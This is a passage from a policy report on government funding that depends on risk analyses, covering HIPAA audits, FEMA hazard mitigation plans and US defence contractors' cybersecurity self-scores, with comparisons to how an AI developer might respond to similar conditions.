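Only nine of the 63 (14 per cent) had an adequate risk analysis, and 34 had made a negligible effort or none that the auditors could see. Results for risk management were worse, partly because an organisation that has not identified its risks cannot plan to reduce them. But some had found a problem and done nothing about it. Several planned to encrypt their data but did not, or took too long.

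The documents the organisations submitted illustrate paper compliance. Some sent policy manuals from a template supplier with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Others sent unrelated documents, such as one about a patient's prescription coverage and a form for employees to acknowledge a code of conduct. Providers often sent records of a security vendor's work but no analysis explaining why they needed it. Many had paid outside firms to do the whole analysis, and those firms often failed to meet the requirements too. This suggests that third-party assessments may be inadequate when the client mainly wants a document for the file.

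The desk audits may have been somewhat harsh. Organisations had little time to reply, and 20 of the 56 that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis said they had misread either the law or the request for documents. Some may have had better material than they submitted. But the on-site audits of 2012, in which the auditors could ask for whatever was missing, had similar results.

The two rounds also show little sign of progress. Four in five providers fell short in 2012, and six in seven covered entities did in 2016–17. The small rise in the failure rate does not show that compliance got worse, because the methods, criteria and mix of organisations differed. But the payment scheme had been running for five years by the second round, so a large improvement should have been visible.

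### What the money added to the law

The audits found that 94 per cent of paid clinicians could produce a risk analysis and that 14 per cent of covered entities had an adequate one. These figures mostly measure different things, because the first covers whether an analysis existed and the second whether it was good enough. Both can be true if most recipients held an analysis that would not have satisfied a privacy auditor.

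The groups also differed, since 27 of the 150 providers in the 2016–17 round (which also covered privacy topics) were pharmacies, which the clinicians' scheme did not cover. The published ratings do not separate organisations that had received the money from the rest, so they do not show how recipients performed.

A rough comparison is still possible, because many providers qualified for the payments, while health plans and business associates did not. Providers did worse than health plans in 2012 (80 per cent lacked a proper analysis, against 57 per cent). In the second round, 14 per cent of covered entities and 17 per cent of business associates had an adequate analysis. If the payments had greatly improved the quality of risk analyses, providers should have done better than the other groups, though they may have started from further behind. Small organisations struggled most in the pilot,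 and 39 per cent of its providers were in the smallest size band, compared with 23 per cent of its health plans. The comparison provides no evidence that the payments raised quality, but it cannot rule out a modest effect.

Money may have done more to get an analysis started. In the 2012 pilot, the most common reason for a failure was that the organisation did not know about the requirement, and this explained 163 of the 593 security findings. Risk analysis was among the security duties that auditees most often did not know about, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site. Organisations could not act on a requirement they had not heard of, but a clinician who wanted $18,000 had to read and answer the question about risk analysis. One small provider in the second round had an inadequate analysis for 2010, a much better one in 2013 and a detailed one in 2015. The dates fit the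 payment scheme, but the auditors did not record what caused the improvement.

The law itself was weakly enforced in those years, so the payments could make a difference. The pilot led to no penalties, according to TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog. *OCR not auditing enough providers, OIG says* reports that the inspector general criticised the Office for Civil Rights for carrying out too few audits and keeping incomplete investigation files. If the office had inspected more often, providers would have had a stronger reason to do the analysis without payment.

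The clearest sign of the payments' influence in the privacy audits is that organisations did narrower risk analyses. Those with some evidence of risk management commonly submitted documents they had prepared for the payment programmes. The auditors found these incomplete because the payment measure covered only patient data in the certified record system, while HIPAA covers all electronic patient data an organisation holds. A hospital could satisfy CMS without analysing the laptops, email and billing software that held other records. An AI developer under a similar condition would probably analyse only the product the government was buying, even if the same underlying model served millions of other users.

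Secrecy played a smaller part than in the break-in investigations that Schwarcz and colleagues studied. Providers kept their analyses to themselves unless an auditor asked, so they had little to fear from rivals or the public. Auditors did not report that any providers avoided the analysis for fear of lawsuits. The causes of failure they recorded were ignorance, limited resources, incomplete work and, in some cases, complete disregard. Confidentiality did not make the analyses thorough, and it kept outsiders from noticing poor ones until the auditors arrived.

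When HHS (2020) published the second round, the privacy office's director, Roger Severino, promised to continue enforcement until health-care organisations "get serious about identifying security risks". By then, according to The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, the office had cited failure to analyse risks more often than any other violation in 11 years of enforcement.

### Record-system safety and the rules for 2026

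Since 2022 CMS has tied payments to a second kind of analysis, which is closer to what people usually mean by safety. Electronic records can harm patients directly, for example if a system shows the wrong drug dose. In 2012 the federal office for health information technology commissioned a set of checklists called the SAFER Guides (Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience). The original set had eight guides with 147 recommendations, plus a ninth that collected the 18 most important, according to *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience*, an account by the experts who revised them.

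A CMS rule required hospitals to answer one yes-or-no question about whether they had assessed themselves against all nine guides that year (CMS 2022, fact sheet). In its 2023 guidance, CMS told hospitals that either answer was acceptable and that only a blank would count against them. In 2024, a hospital that answered "no" would automatically fail the whole programme, according to CMS's *Calendar Year 2024 Program Requirements* page.

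The 2024 change could have shown how a penalty affects self-assessment, but figures for the share of hospitals that answered "no" before then do not appear to be public. Those figures would be useful because hospitals had no reason to lie while a "no" carried no penalty. After the change, a "yes" could mean that staff had worked through 147 recommendations or that an administrator had ticked a box. A funder that plans to make an attestation compulsory can learn more from a trial year in which respondents can answer "no" without penalty, provided that it publishes the results and inspects some of the answers afterwards.

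CMS does little to check clinicians' answers. Clinicians attest only to the guide with the most important recommendations, and CMS told them in its instructions that they did not need to submit any documents and that a "yes" meant they were "acting in good faith". CMS's *2025 MIPS Promoting Interoperability High Priority Practices SAFER Guide Fact Sheet* repeats this and recommends keeping the assessment in case of an audit.

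Some hospitals evidently put effort into these requirements. CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, told CMS that its members counted the compulsory but unscored measures, including the risk analysis and the SAFER Guides, among their largest challenges. Hospitals that ticked the boxes without doing the work would find these measures easy. But CHIME was responding to a proposal for stricter scoring, so it had a reason to stress the burden.

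By 2026 penalties had replaced the payments. Medicaid's incentive payments ended in December 2021, and Medicare moved clinicians into a broader system that adjusts their fees. According to CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026), a hospital that fails to meet the programme's requirements loses three-quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. A critical access hospital, usually a small rural one, that fails to meet them receives 100 per cent of its reasonable costs instead of 101 per cent.

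CMS has also widened the attestations for 2026. A hospital must now confirm that it has carried out security risk management as well as the analysis, and that it has assessed itself against all eight of the revised SAFER Guides published in 2025. Risk management is the part of the duty on which 94 per cent of covered entities had fallen short. Adding it to the attestation changes less than it seems to, because HIPAA already required it and the clinicians' measure of 2011 already mentioned correcting deficiencies. Hospitals will report by entering "Yes" in a web portal between 1 January and 1 March 2027, and those that fail will receive the lower rates from October 2027.

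## Disaster risk assessments required for US mitigation grants

A county that wants federal money for flood defences must submit its risk analysis, whereas hospitals only have to attest to theirs. Officials read the analysis before the county can have the grant. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has run this scheme for more than twenty years. The grants pay for mitigation, which is work that reduces the damage from future disasters, such as enlarging storm drains or raising houses above flood level. FEMA also helps to pay for the analysis, so it bears part of the cost c in the first section's model.

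### What a plan contains and who approves it

To receive most mitigation grants, a state, tribe or local government needs a hazard mitigation plan that FEMA has approved. Congress created this condition in the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000, and it took effect for local governments on 1 November 2004. According to FEMA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2025), the plan must document how officials drew it up, assess the risks, set out a strategy for reducing them and explain how the government will keep the plan current.

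The risk assessment has three parts:

1. The planners identify the natural hazards that could strike the area and profile each one, covering where it could happen, how severe it could be and how likely it is.
2. They describe the buildings, infrastructure and critical facilities in its path.
3. They estimate the losses.

The risk assessment and the mitigation strategy together form a complete safety analysis. FEMA listed the required elements on a form called the "Crosswalk" (Frazier et al., 2013), and its reviewers now use a similar checklist.

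A local government sends its plan to the state, where FEMA expects a review to take about 20 hours, and then to a FEMA regional office, which spends about 40 hours on it. In March 2024, five states (Florida, North Dakota, Ohio, Vermont and Wisconsin) had permission to approve local plans themselves, according to FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Plan Status* page. After five years, the local government must revise the plan and submit it again, or it loses its eligibility.

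A community does not need a mitigation plan to receive emergency aid after a disaster. In extraordinary circumstances, FEMA can also award a post-disaster mitigation grant to a community without a plan, and the community then has 12 months to get one approved.

A state with a standard plan can receive post-disaster mitigation money worth up to 15 per cent of the federal disaster assistance. The limit rises to 20 per cent if the state has an "enhanced" plan, for which it must show that it runs a comprehensive programme and can manage the extra money. Fourteen states had enhanced plans by March 2024.

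### What the plans cost and who pays

FEMA's 2025 statement to the White House budget office contains estimates of what the plans cost and how many governments will submit them:

| Type of plan | Average cost | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| New local or tribal plan | $191,667 | 56 |
| Update of a local or tribal plan | $113,347 | 560 |
| Update of a standard state plan | $470,331 | 8 |
| Update of an enhanced state plan | $405,424 | 3 |

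These figures imply total spending of about $79 million a year. FEMA expects to spend about $2.1 million in staff time reading the plans, or less than three cents for every dollar spent writing them. The averages come from grant awards, so they leave out plans that communities wrote without federal help, which may have been cheaper.

Several FEMA programmes have paid for planning. Under FEMA's rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, states can spend up to 7 per cent of their post-disaster mitigation money on it. A community that applies for a planning grant has to promise FEMA that it will produce an approved plan. The grant therefore pays for a document that passes the review, and the reviewers don't reward a community for doing more than that.

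### How many governments have plans

Before mitigation grants required risk assessments, few states made their local governments plan for disasters. The planning scholar Raymond Burby said that only ten required hazard plans, according to Claims Journal's *New Reports Says Hazard Planning Decreases Insured Losses from Disasters* (2002). Some communities planned without a state mandate, so this count is a rough baseline.

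Local governments were slow at first to adopt hazard mitigation plans. Three years after the 2004 deadline, 67 per cent still had no approved plan, according to *Local hazard mitigation plans* (2013). By September 2016, 22,582 local governments had one, covering over 81 per cent of the US population (FEMA's archived status page). In March 2024, more than 25,200 had one, covering nearly 84.5 per cent. All 50 states had plans in both 2016 and 2024.

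The share of the population covered by plans is much higher than the share of governments with plans, because the places without them tend to be small. The count of governments can fall as well as rise, because plans expire. Three months after the March 2024 figure, FEMA counted about 400 fewer local governments with plans, although the share of the population covered had risen slightly.

Neighbouring governments may produce one plan together, and most have done so. Each becomes eligible by taking part and formally adopting the plan. If 560 local and tribal plans come up for renewal each year, there are about 2,800 in a five-year cycle, or one for every nine governments. An average update would then cost each government about $12,600 every five years, before any federal grant.

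The condition probably caused many of these analyses. FEMA had no comparison group, but most states did not require such plans in 2002, and the number of plans rose once money depended on them. The evidence that the condition led to additional analyses is stronger here than for the health-record payments, because HIPAA already required every provider to analyse its risks.

### How good the plans are

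Researchers score hazard mitigation plans by content analysis, marking each plan against a list of what a good one should contain. For example, Feinberg scored 34 county-level plans in *What factors influence the quality of hazard mitigation plans in Washington State?* and noted that there was little earlier work on the quality of the state's plans.

Most state plans have risk assessments that meet a majority of FEMA's requirements, according to *Evaluating the Quality of State Hazard Mitigation Plans Based on Hazard Identification*. But only 27 state plans examined either how hazard risk varies within the state or social vulnerability, meaning how badly a hazard would hurt different groups of people, and only seven examined both. A statewide average for flood risk doesn't show which towns are most at risk, and officials need to know that to decide where to spend. Plans that scored risks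 numerically did better on average.

This result is better than what the privacy auditors found at hospitals and insurers. FEMA's reviewers had read every state plan before approving it, so a missing element could delay funding. States evidently did most of what the checklist required, and many did nothing beyond it.

Hu (2015), in *Evaluating Climate Change Mitigation and Adaptation Policies*, scored all 50 state mitigation plans on 18 indicators of how they dealt with climate change. FEMA had issued a directive on climate change in 2011, but Hu found that the plans treated it unevenly and differed widely between states. In 2025 FEMA removed requirements related to climate change and equity from its guide for state plans, according to NACCHO's *Mitigation Planning Guide* page for local health officials. When a funder sets the standard for an analysis, a change of government can alter what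 recipients have to examine.

Local plans are persistently weak on land use. Keeping new houses off a floodplain is a cheap way to prevent damage, but local governments have been slow to adopt such measures. FEMA requires a county to identify the floodplain but not to stop building there, so a county that wants growth can produce an accurate risk assessment and keep issuing permits.

The evidence that plans reduce losses is encouraging but indirect. In 2002 Burby reported lower insured losses in communities that considered natural hazards, but those communities had planned before any federal grant depended on it, and may have cared more than communities that planned to qualify for grants. In the Mississippi River basin, counties with better plans and more resilient communities have had smaller flood losses. *Disaster risk reduction, community resilience, and policy effectiveness* reports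 that counties that received post-disaster mitigation grants after disasters between 2010 and 2015 were likely to suffer less property damage later. Local governments generally needed a plan to get these grants, so this result cannot separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the projects the grants funded, such as drains and sea walls.

### Consultants, templates and places without staff

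FEMA estimates that 78 per cent of the cost of a plan goes to contractors and 17.5 per cent to the government's own staff. Contractors can supply skills that a small county lacks, but they can also reuse the same text for different clients.

Riley, Bertrand and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Hazard Mitigation Planning Needs in Low-Capacity Jurisdictions*, ran focus groups with 31 planners, emergency managers and other officials who worked in about 160 places in Oklahoma, Arkansas, Texas and Louisiana. Eight participants said that their community had no staff for hazard mitigation planning. One participant, who used the same template for several places, said that different reviewers sent the plans back for different reasons. The participant described the process as "more of a pass/fail plan review", with little advice on what to improve.

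FEMA's review form has a section for advice on improving plans. In the version in Missouri SEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Plan Review Tool*, reviewers are supposed to describe a plan's strengths and how the community could improve it beyond the minimum. Missouri also requires every county-level plan to follow a standard outline. A shared outline makes plans easier to compare and check, so it is not a sign that counties are complying only on paper. But the contents may be standard too, and a reviewer in a regional office may not know a county well enough to notice.

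Several focus group participants saw little benefit from the time they spent on a plan and little chance of beating larger places to a grant. Riley and colleagues recruited people from communities that considered themselves short of capacity, and only 17 of the 31 were still taking part in the last round, so these complaints do not represent all local governments. But they help explain why large parts of the four states had expired plans or none in both 2022 and 2025.

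States differ in how they help such places. Smith, Lyles and Berke (2013), in *The Role of the State in Building Local Capacity and Commitment*, identified six kinds of support: staff, funding and policymaking, cost-sharing, technical assistance, raising local awareness and help with land use. In a briefing on California, Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and Washington, Smith and colleagues concluded that these states concentrated more on building local capacity than on providing assistance. Capacity building through training does little for a county with no staff to train.

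Having to renew plans every five years adds to the burden. Colorado's emergency management division told FEMA in 2025 that risk data change little in five years and that full updates divert effort from carrying out the plans. It proposed that plans last at least seven years, with an annual review of the planned actions. It also objected to the rule that a plan must include at least one action for every hazard, because communities respond with long lists of projects that they cannot afford or that local people do not support. Such lists pass review, but residents learn little from them about what their government will do.

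In 2024 FEMA tested a generative AI tool that drafted parts of hazard mitigation plans from public sources. FEMA found gaps in the tool, did not release it, and does not intend to develop it further. A working version would help communities without staff to write plans, but it would also make it easier to submit a plan that nobody in the community had thought about.

### What happened when FEMA cancelled its main programme

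Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) was FEMA's main grant programme for projects that reduce disaster risk in advance. On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced it was ending BRIC and cancelling awards from 2020 to 2023. The cancelled awards included money for updating mitigation plans, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Communities that had completed the required risk assessments, some of them years earlier, lost grants they had already won.

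Twenty states sued in July 2025 over the termination of FEMA's BRIC grant programme. The government replied that it had not terminated the programme. In December the U.S. District Court (2025) declared the termination unlawful but did not order FEMA to award any particular grant (Congressional Research Service, *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025*, 2026). The states went back to court in February 2026 because FEMA was still not distributing the money (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Secures Court Order Requiring Trump Administration*, 2026). On 6 March the judge gave FEMA 21 days to invite applications again, according to *FEMA Ordered to Restart BRIC Program* by the floodplain managers' association ASFPM.

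On 25 March FEMA (2026) offered $1 billion in new grants. It also removed BRIC's funding for mitigation planning, saying it wanted to shift responsibility to the states. But it kept the requirement to have a mitigation plan. The North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Notice of Funding Availability for BRIC FY24-25* still requires local applicants to have an approved plan by the deadline. Communities must now do the analysis for these plans without BRIC funding.

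Some planning money remained. In 2026 a Virginia planning commission received $136,500 in federal funds to update a hazard mitigation plan for two counties (Shore Daily News' *Eastern Shore hazard mitigation plan receives $136,500 in federal funding*). FEMA also approved $150,000 for a plan covering five West Virginia counties, according to WWNR, a local radio station.

The grants have become less certain. The Congressional Research Service found that FEMA approved no new mitigation funding between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, except for projects requested by members of Congress. Funding was already slow. Of the $2.295 billion that BRIC offered for the 2022 financial year, FEMA had committed $359 million, or about 16 per cent, by January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the backlog of BRIC projects at $2.2 billion in September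 2026, and some Californian communities had abandoned theirs because of the delays (CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*).

It is too early to tell whether communities will stop planning. FEMA's June 2024 count predates the cancellation, and a plan approved that month remains valid until 2029. If a county stops planning, the map will not show it until the county's current plan expires.

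### Which reasons for taking part apply to a company

The reward for writing a plan was large compared with the cost. Federal programmes that require a plan can pay between 75 and 90 per cent of a project's cost, according to NAEFO's *Does Your Community Have a FEMA Approved Hazard Mitigation Plan*, and the 2026 round offered up to $20 million per project. One plan also gave a community access to several programmes for five years. An AI developer could have a similar incentive if a single analysis qualified it for many contracts. But an analysis of an AI model would go out of date much sooner than an analysis of a floodplain, because the developer may change or replace the model within months. Renewal every five years would be too infrequent to be useful, so the developer would have to bear the higher cost of renewing the analysis with every major release.

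FEMA could pay for planning because the work was easy to define and much of it could be bought. A funder could pay an AI developer's assessors in the same way. That would reduce c, which is rarely the main obstacle for a large company, but would not change the exposure cost d.

Sharing the work also made it affordable. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for firms that build products on the same model to share one analysis of it and each add a study of its own use. Competing developers have less reason to cooperate, since each would have to show the others how its model works.

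Local governments also had little to hide. FEMA does not ask for trade secrets or promise confidentiality. It does not keep copies of the plans, and directs anyone who wants to read one to the government that wrote it. No rival gains from reading about a town's flood risk. Some officials may worry that a frank assessment will lower property prices, but anyone can already see the river. An AI developer would lose much more from disclosure, and even a generous grant might not persuade it to write a candid analysis for a public file.

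The people at risk from a flood elect the officials who write the mitigation plan, and their taxes pay for repairing the damage, so their government benefits from a good analysis even if it never wins a grant. Strangers whom an AI product could harm have no similar influence over its developer.

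## Cybersecurity self-assessments required of US defence contractors

About 200,000 private companies supply the US military, and many of them keep sensitive government information on their own computers. The Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War by the Trump administration) has written cybersecurity requirements into their contracts since 2016. Since late 2020 it has also made contractors score themselves against those requirements. Unlike hospitals in the health-record scheme, which only had to answer yes or no, defence contractors have to report a number that an auditor or whistleblower can later check against their actual security.

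### The contract clause and its 110 requirements

The clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, covers contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information". This information, such as technical data about a weapon part, isn't secret, but a law or policy requires people to protect it. The contractor has to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. It also has to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties on to its subcontractors, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a page for North Carolina firms that do military work.

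Three of the 110 requirements come close to a safety analysis: the contractor must periodically assess the risks to its operations, its assets and individuals, scan its systems for vulnerabilities, and fix the ones it finds in line with its risk assessment. Most of the others are specific safeguards, such as strong passwords, encryption and locks on server rooms. NIST has already worked out what a typical contractor needs, so the clause requires mostly implementation and little analysis. An AI funder could not easily copy this approach, because there is no comparable list of agreed safeguards for AI models.

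### How a contractor calculates its score

The department's scoring method starts at 110 and deducts points for each requirement the contractor has not met, with larger deductions for gaps that would help an attacker more.

| Points lost | Requirements | Example | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Scanning for vulnerabilities | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | Assessing risks periodically | 42 |
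| 1 | 51 | Fixing the vulnerabilities found | 51 |
| Total | 109 | | 313 |

The remaining requirement is a written plan describing the system and its security. It has no points attached, because a contractor without a plan cannot produce a score at all. A contractor that has a plan and nothing else scores 110 − 313 = −203. (Two of the five-point requirements, on encryption and on a second proof of identity at login, cost only three points if the contractor has partly met them.)

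The three requirements closest to a safety analysis are assessing risks (3 points), scanning systems (5 points) and fixing vulnerabilities (1 point). Together they are worth 9 points, so a contractor that met every other requirement but none of these could truthfully report a score of 101 out of 110, which would suggest to readers that the company was in good shape.

An interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 requires a contractor to have a current score in the department's supplier database before it can win a new contract. The rule sets no minimum, so a contractor can legally report a bad score. But the buyer can see the score, and few companies would want to show a negative one.

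### What the inspector general found

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were protecting the information they held. The audit team picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). It dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they held no such information, or they kept it on government networks. It then added one contractor from an earlier audit to the remaining nine. For one of the ten, the auditors discuss only a security incident, in which classified information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years.

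A second audit examined ten academic and research contractors. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) found many of the same faults:

| Weakness | 2019 audit (10 contractors) | 2022 audit (10 contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| No second proof of identity at login | 7 | 4, counted together with weak passwords |
| Weak passwords | 7 | see above |
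| Did not identify vulnerabilities | 2 | 3, counted together with slow fixes |
| Did not fix vulnerabilities in time | 6 | see above |
| Did not protect information on removable media | 6 | 5 |
| Weak physical security | 2 | 2 |

Neither sample was random, so we cannot estimate a failure rate for all contractors from these counts. The 2022 figures look a little better, but they cover universities and research firms, which may differ from the companies in the first audit.

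In 2019, more contractors failed to fix vulnerabilities than failed to look for them. Similarly, the privacy auditors found that hospitals did worse on risk management than on risk analysis. The scoring method gives contractors little reason to fix more vulnerabilities, since scanning for them is worth five points and fixing them is worth one.

Some contractors knew about a requirement and chose not to meet it. A system administrator at one small firm told the auditors that requiring a second proof of identity caused small businesses financial hardship. Officials at another firm thought it unnecessary because their building was secure. Both firms' contracts required it. Better publicity would not have helped these two firms, though it might have helped the health-care providers who had never heard of their duty.

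In 2019 the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before or after an award, and they did not always know which contracts involved protected information. They also failed to mark some of the documents they sent. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents. The inspector general recommended checking compliance before each award and at least once a year afterwards.

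Three years later, the auditors gave the same cause for the weaknesses they found. The 2020 rule did not cover older contracts, including the ones they had reviewed. The auditors proposed assessing those contractors too, but the department's head of contracting policy objected that this would require new rules and negotiations and be a substantial burden. The auditors replied that contracting officers already had the authority. In 2023, a special report by the inspector general reviewed five audits from the previous five years and found the same weaknesses recurring.

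Outsiders learn little about individual companies from any of this. The audits call the contractors A to J because publishing a company's proprietary data is a federal crime. Customers and investors could not use the audits to avoid a careless firm, so the companies worried only about what the department would do.

### MORSECORP's score

The clearest example of a false score comes from MORSECORP, a software company with Army and Air Force contracts. The dates and scores are from the Department of Justice, except the date of the lawsuit, which is from the law firm Foley (2025).

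1. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104.
2. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142.
3. In January 2023 its own head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive under the False Claims Act.
4. In March 2023 the government served the company with a subpoena.
5. In June 2023 the company corrected its score.
6. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

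A company that scores 104 has lost six points, so it is missing between two and six requirements. A company that scores −142 has lost 252 points, so it is missing at least 56 requirements, more than half of the list. Differences of opinion over a few borderline items could not explain a gap of 246 points.

The false score stayed in the department's database for almost two and a half years, including eleven months after the company learned the correct one. The government's case covered claims for payment from January 2018 to February 2023. The company settled, so no court ruled on whether it lied. It may have believed its first score, although the government alleged that it knew it had not met the requirements. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after a third-party assessment produced a lower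 one.

The consultant's finding therefore became evidence against the company that had paid for it. Some of the lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues discouraged written reports because of this risk. A contractor that never hires a consultant has no lower score on file, so a cautious lawyer might conclude from this case that it is safer not to hire one. Correcting the score at once is the better response, but it requires the contractor to admit to the customer that the earlier score was wrong.

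The False Claims Act can also reward employees who report false claims. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement. The person who runs a company's security usually knows whether its score is honest, so rewarding that person for reporting can expose false scores that a government auditor would miss. The same would apply to staff who test AI models, if their employer had certified its tests to the government.

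### How often false scores are caught

The Justice Department began an initiative against cyber-fraud in 2021. The settlement with MORSECORP was the initiative's ninth and only the third to focus on the NIST requirements, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Even if all nine had involved defence contractors, that would be about one settlement for every 1,300 companies in the group from which the inspector general drew the 2019 sample.

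Counting settlements understates how often the department detects false scores, because it can also deal with them quietly. But the rate is so far below the 39 per cent required in the first section's model that no realistic penalty could make up the difference. A company that cared only about money would take the risk. Many companies probably behave better, because they would lose customers over a fraud case or because their engineers want to protect their own networks.

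The settlements have continued, and some are larger. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and a related aerospace company would pay $13 million, more than any settlement under the initiative up to April 2025. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies had lacked system security plans for long periods between 2018 and 2024, had not fully implemented the required safeguards and had submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems. A contractor can therefore be liable for a false analysis that has not caused any harm, whereas an ordinary lawsuit for damages requires someone to have been harmed.

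### The move to outside assessors

After the 2019 audit the department decided to stop relying on contractors' own reports. It set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and simplified it after small businesses complained about its cost and complexity. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes three levels:

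| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessment centre, every three years |

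Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A contractor must have the required level when the contract is awarded, so a promise to comply is not enough.

The department planned to phase the programme in over 36 months from 10 November 2025. Self-assessments came first, and the second phase, which was to begin on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type.

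Contractors hire and pay their outside assessors, which creates the same conflict of interest that may have weakened the outside analyses hospitals bought. The department tried to control this conflict through accreditation. A private body, The Cyber AB, authorises assessor firms under a contract that costs the government nothing, and each firm must first pass an assessment by the department's own centre. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department had not carried out the authorisation process effectively, so a firm might assess contractors without having met every requirement itself.

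There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed the department's assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for the assessment. If only one in ten of the 200,000 companies needed an outside assessment, each of the 92 firms would have to complete about 72 a year to cover them all in three years. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would respond if the private sector could not meet the demand. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of the programme. In May 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the department needed thousands of assessors, not about 100.

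### Why the department suspended outside assessments

On 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended the second phase and ordered a 60-day review of the whole programme. In a companion memo, the under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, told officials to remove the requirements for outside and government certification from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

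The department argued in its memo that the cost of compliance, the shortage of assessors and complicated timelines were "forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out of DoW contracts" (quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*). The model in the first section predicts that a company will opt out when its contract is small and its funder checks carefully.

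Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, report their scores and affirm every year that they comply. The department has said it will enforce this through self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by its own staff. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a binding instruction of 3 September formalised the removal of outside assessments from contracts. On 9 September, Davies said the department had reviewed more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which favoured a pause and some reform. In October the reform task force set out short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Outside assessments were still suspended on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee.

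### What contractors did after the suspension

The suspension gives a rare chance to see what recipients do when a funder removes part of a condition. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors, 78.2 per cent of firms were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor, while 21.9 per cent had delayed it or slowed down a lot. About a fifth had paused spending on certification, but for each of several kinds of cybersecurity spending, between 75 and 84 per cent reported no change.

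The survey is better evidence that a requirement can outlast its official suspension, once companies have passed it down their supply chains, than that most contractors would have had themselves assessed without it. Contractors still had reasons to continue, because the 110 requirements applied and the department might bring the outside assessments back. Main contractors also kept up the pressure on their suppliers. Only 23.3 per cent of these main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for subcontractors, and 39.5 per cent were undecided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin, which ran the survey, also sells the assessments whose value it was asking about.

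### The case for checking and the cost to small firms

The Cyber AB told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. The Cyber AB has an interest in this view because its work depends on outside assessments. But the inspector general's audits and the MORSECORP case support its view, and neither the auditors nor the Justice Department had a financial interest in outside assessments.

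Contractors' confidence that they comply is a poor substitute for a check. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell to this market, published surveys of contractors in the same week of August. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that both surveys found contractors had become more confident, but their ability to prove that they complied had not kept up. Vendors of compliance products gain from making contractors look unprepared, so their findings deserve caution. A contractor may also have good security and poor records. But a score without evidence is of little use to a buyer, who has no other way of judging it. The security attestations that the government has asked of software suppliers have the same weakness.

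Small firms have a reasonable complaint about cost. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, a small business would still pay about two-thirds as much without an outside assessor. Both figures are several times the department's own estimate for an assessment alone, so they probably include much of the cost of meeting the requirements, which contractors had already agreed to meet. A firm shocked by the $593,800 estimate may not have been meeting the requirements in its contract.

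That argument is less persuasive for the smallest firms. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. This is about $40,000 per employee, and a contract that earned less than the full amount in profit would not justify it.

Some of the cost comes from the department's careless marking of information. Witnesses at the hearing said that officials mark information inconsistently, so companies protect whole sets of documents when only a small part needs it. Lattie said the department's task force had also concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one manufacturer wanted subcontractors to be able to ask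 the government directly what needs protection. In 2019, before the certification programme existed, the inspector general had already criticised how documents were marked.

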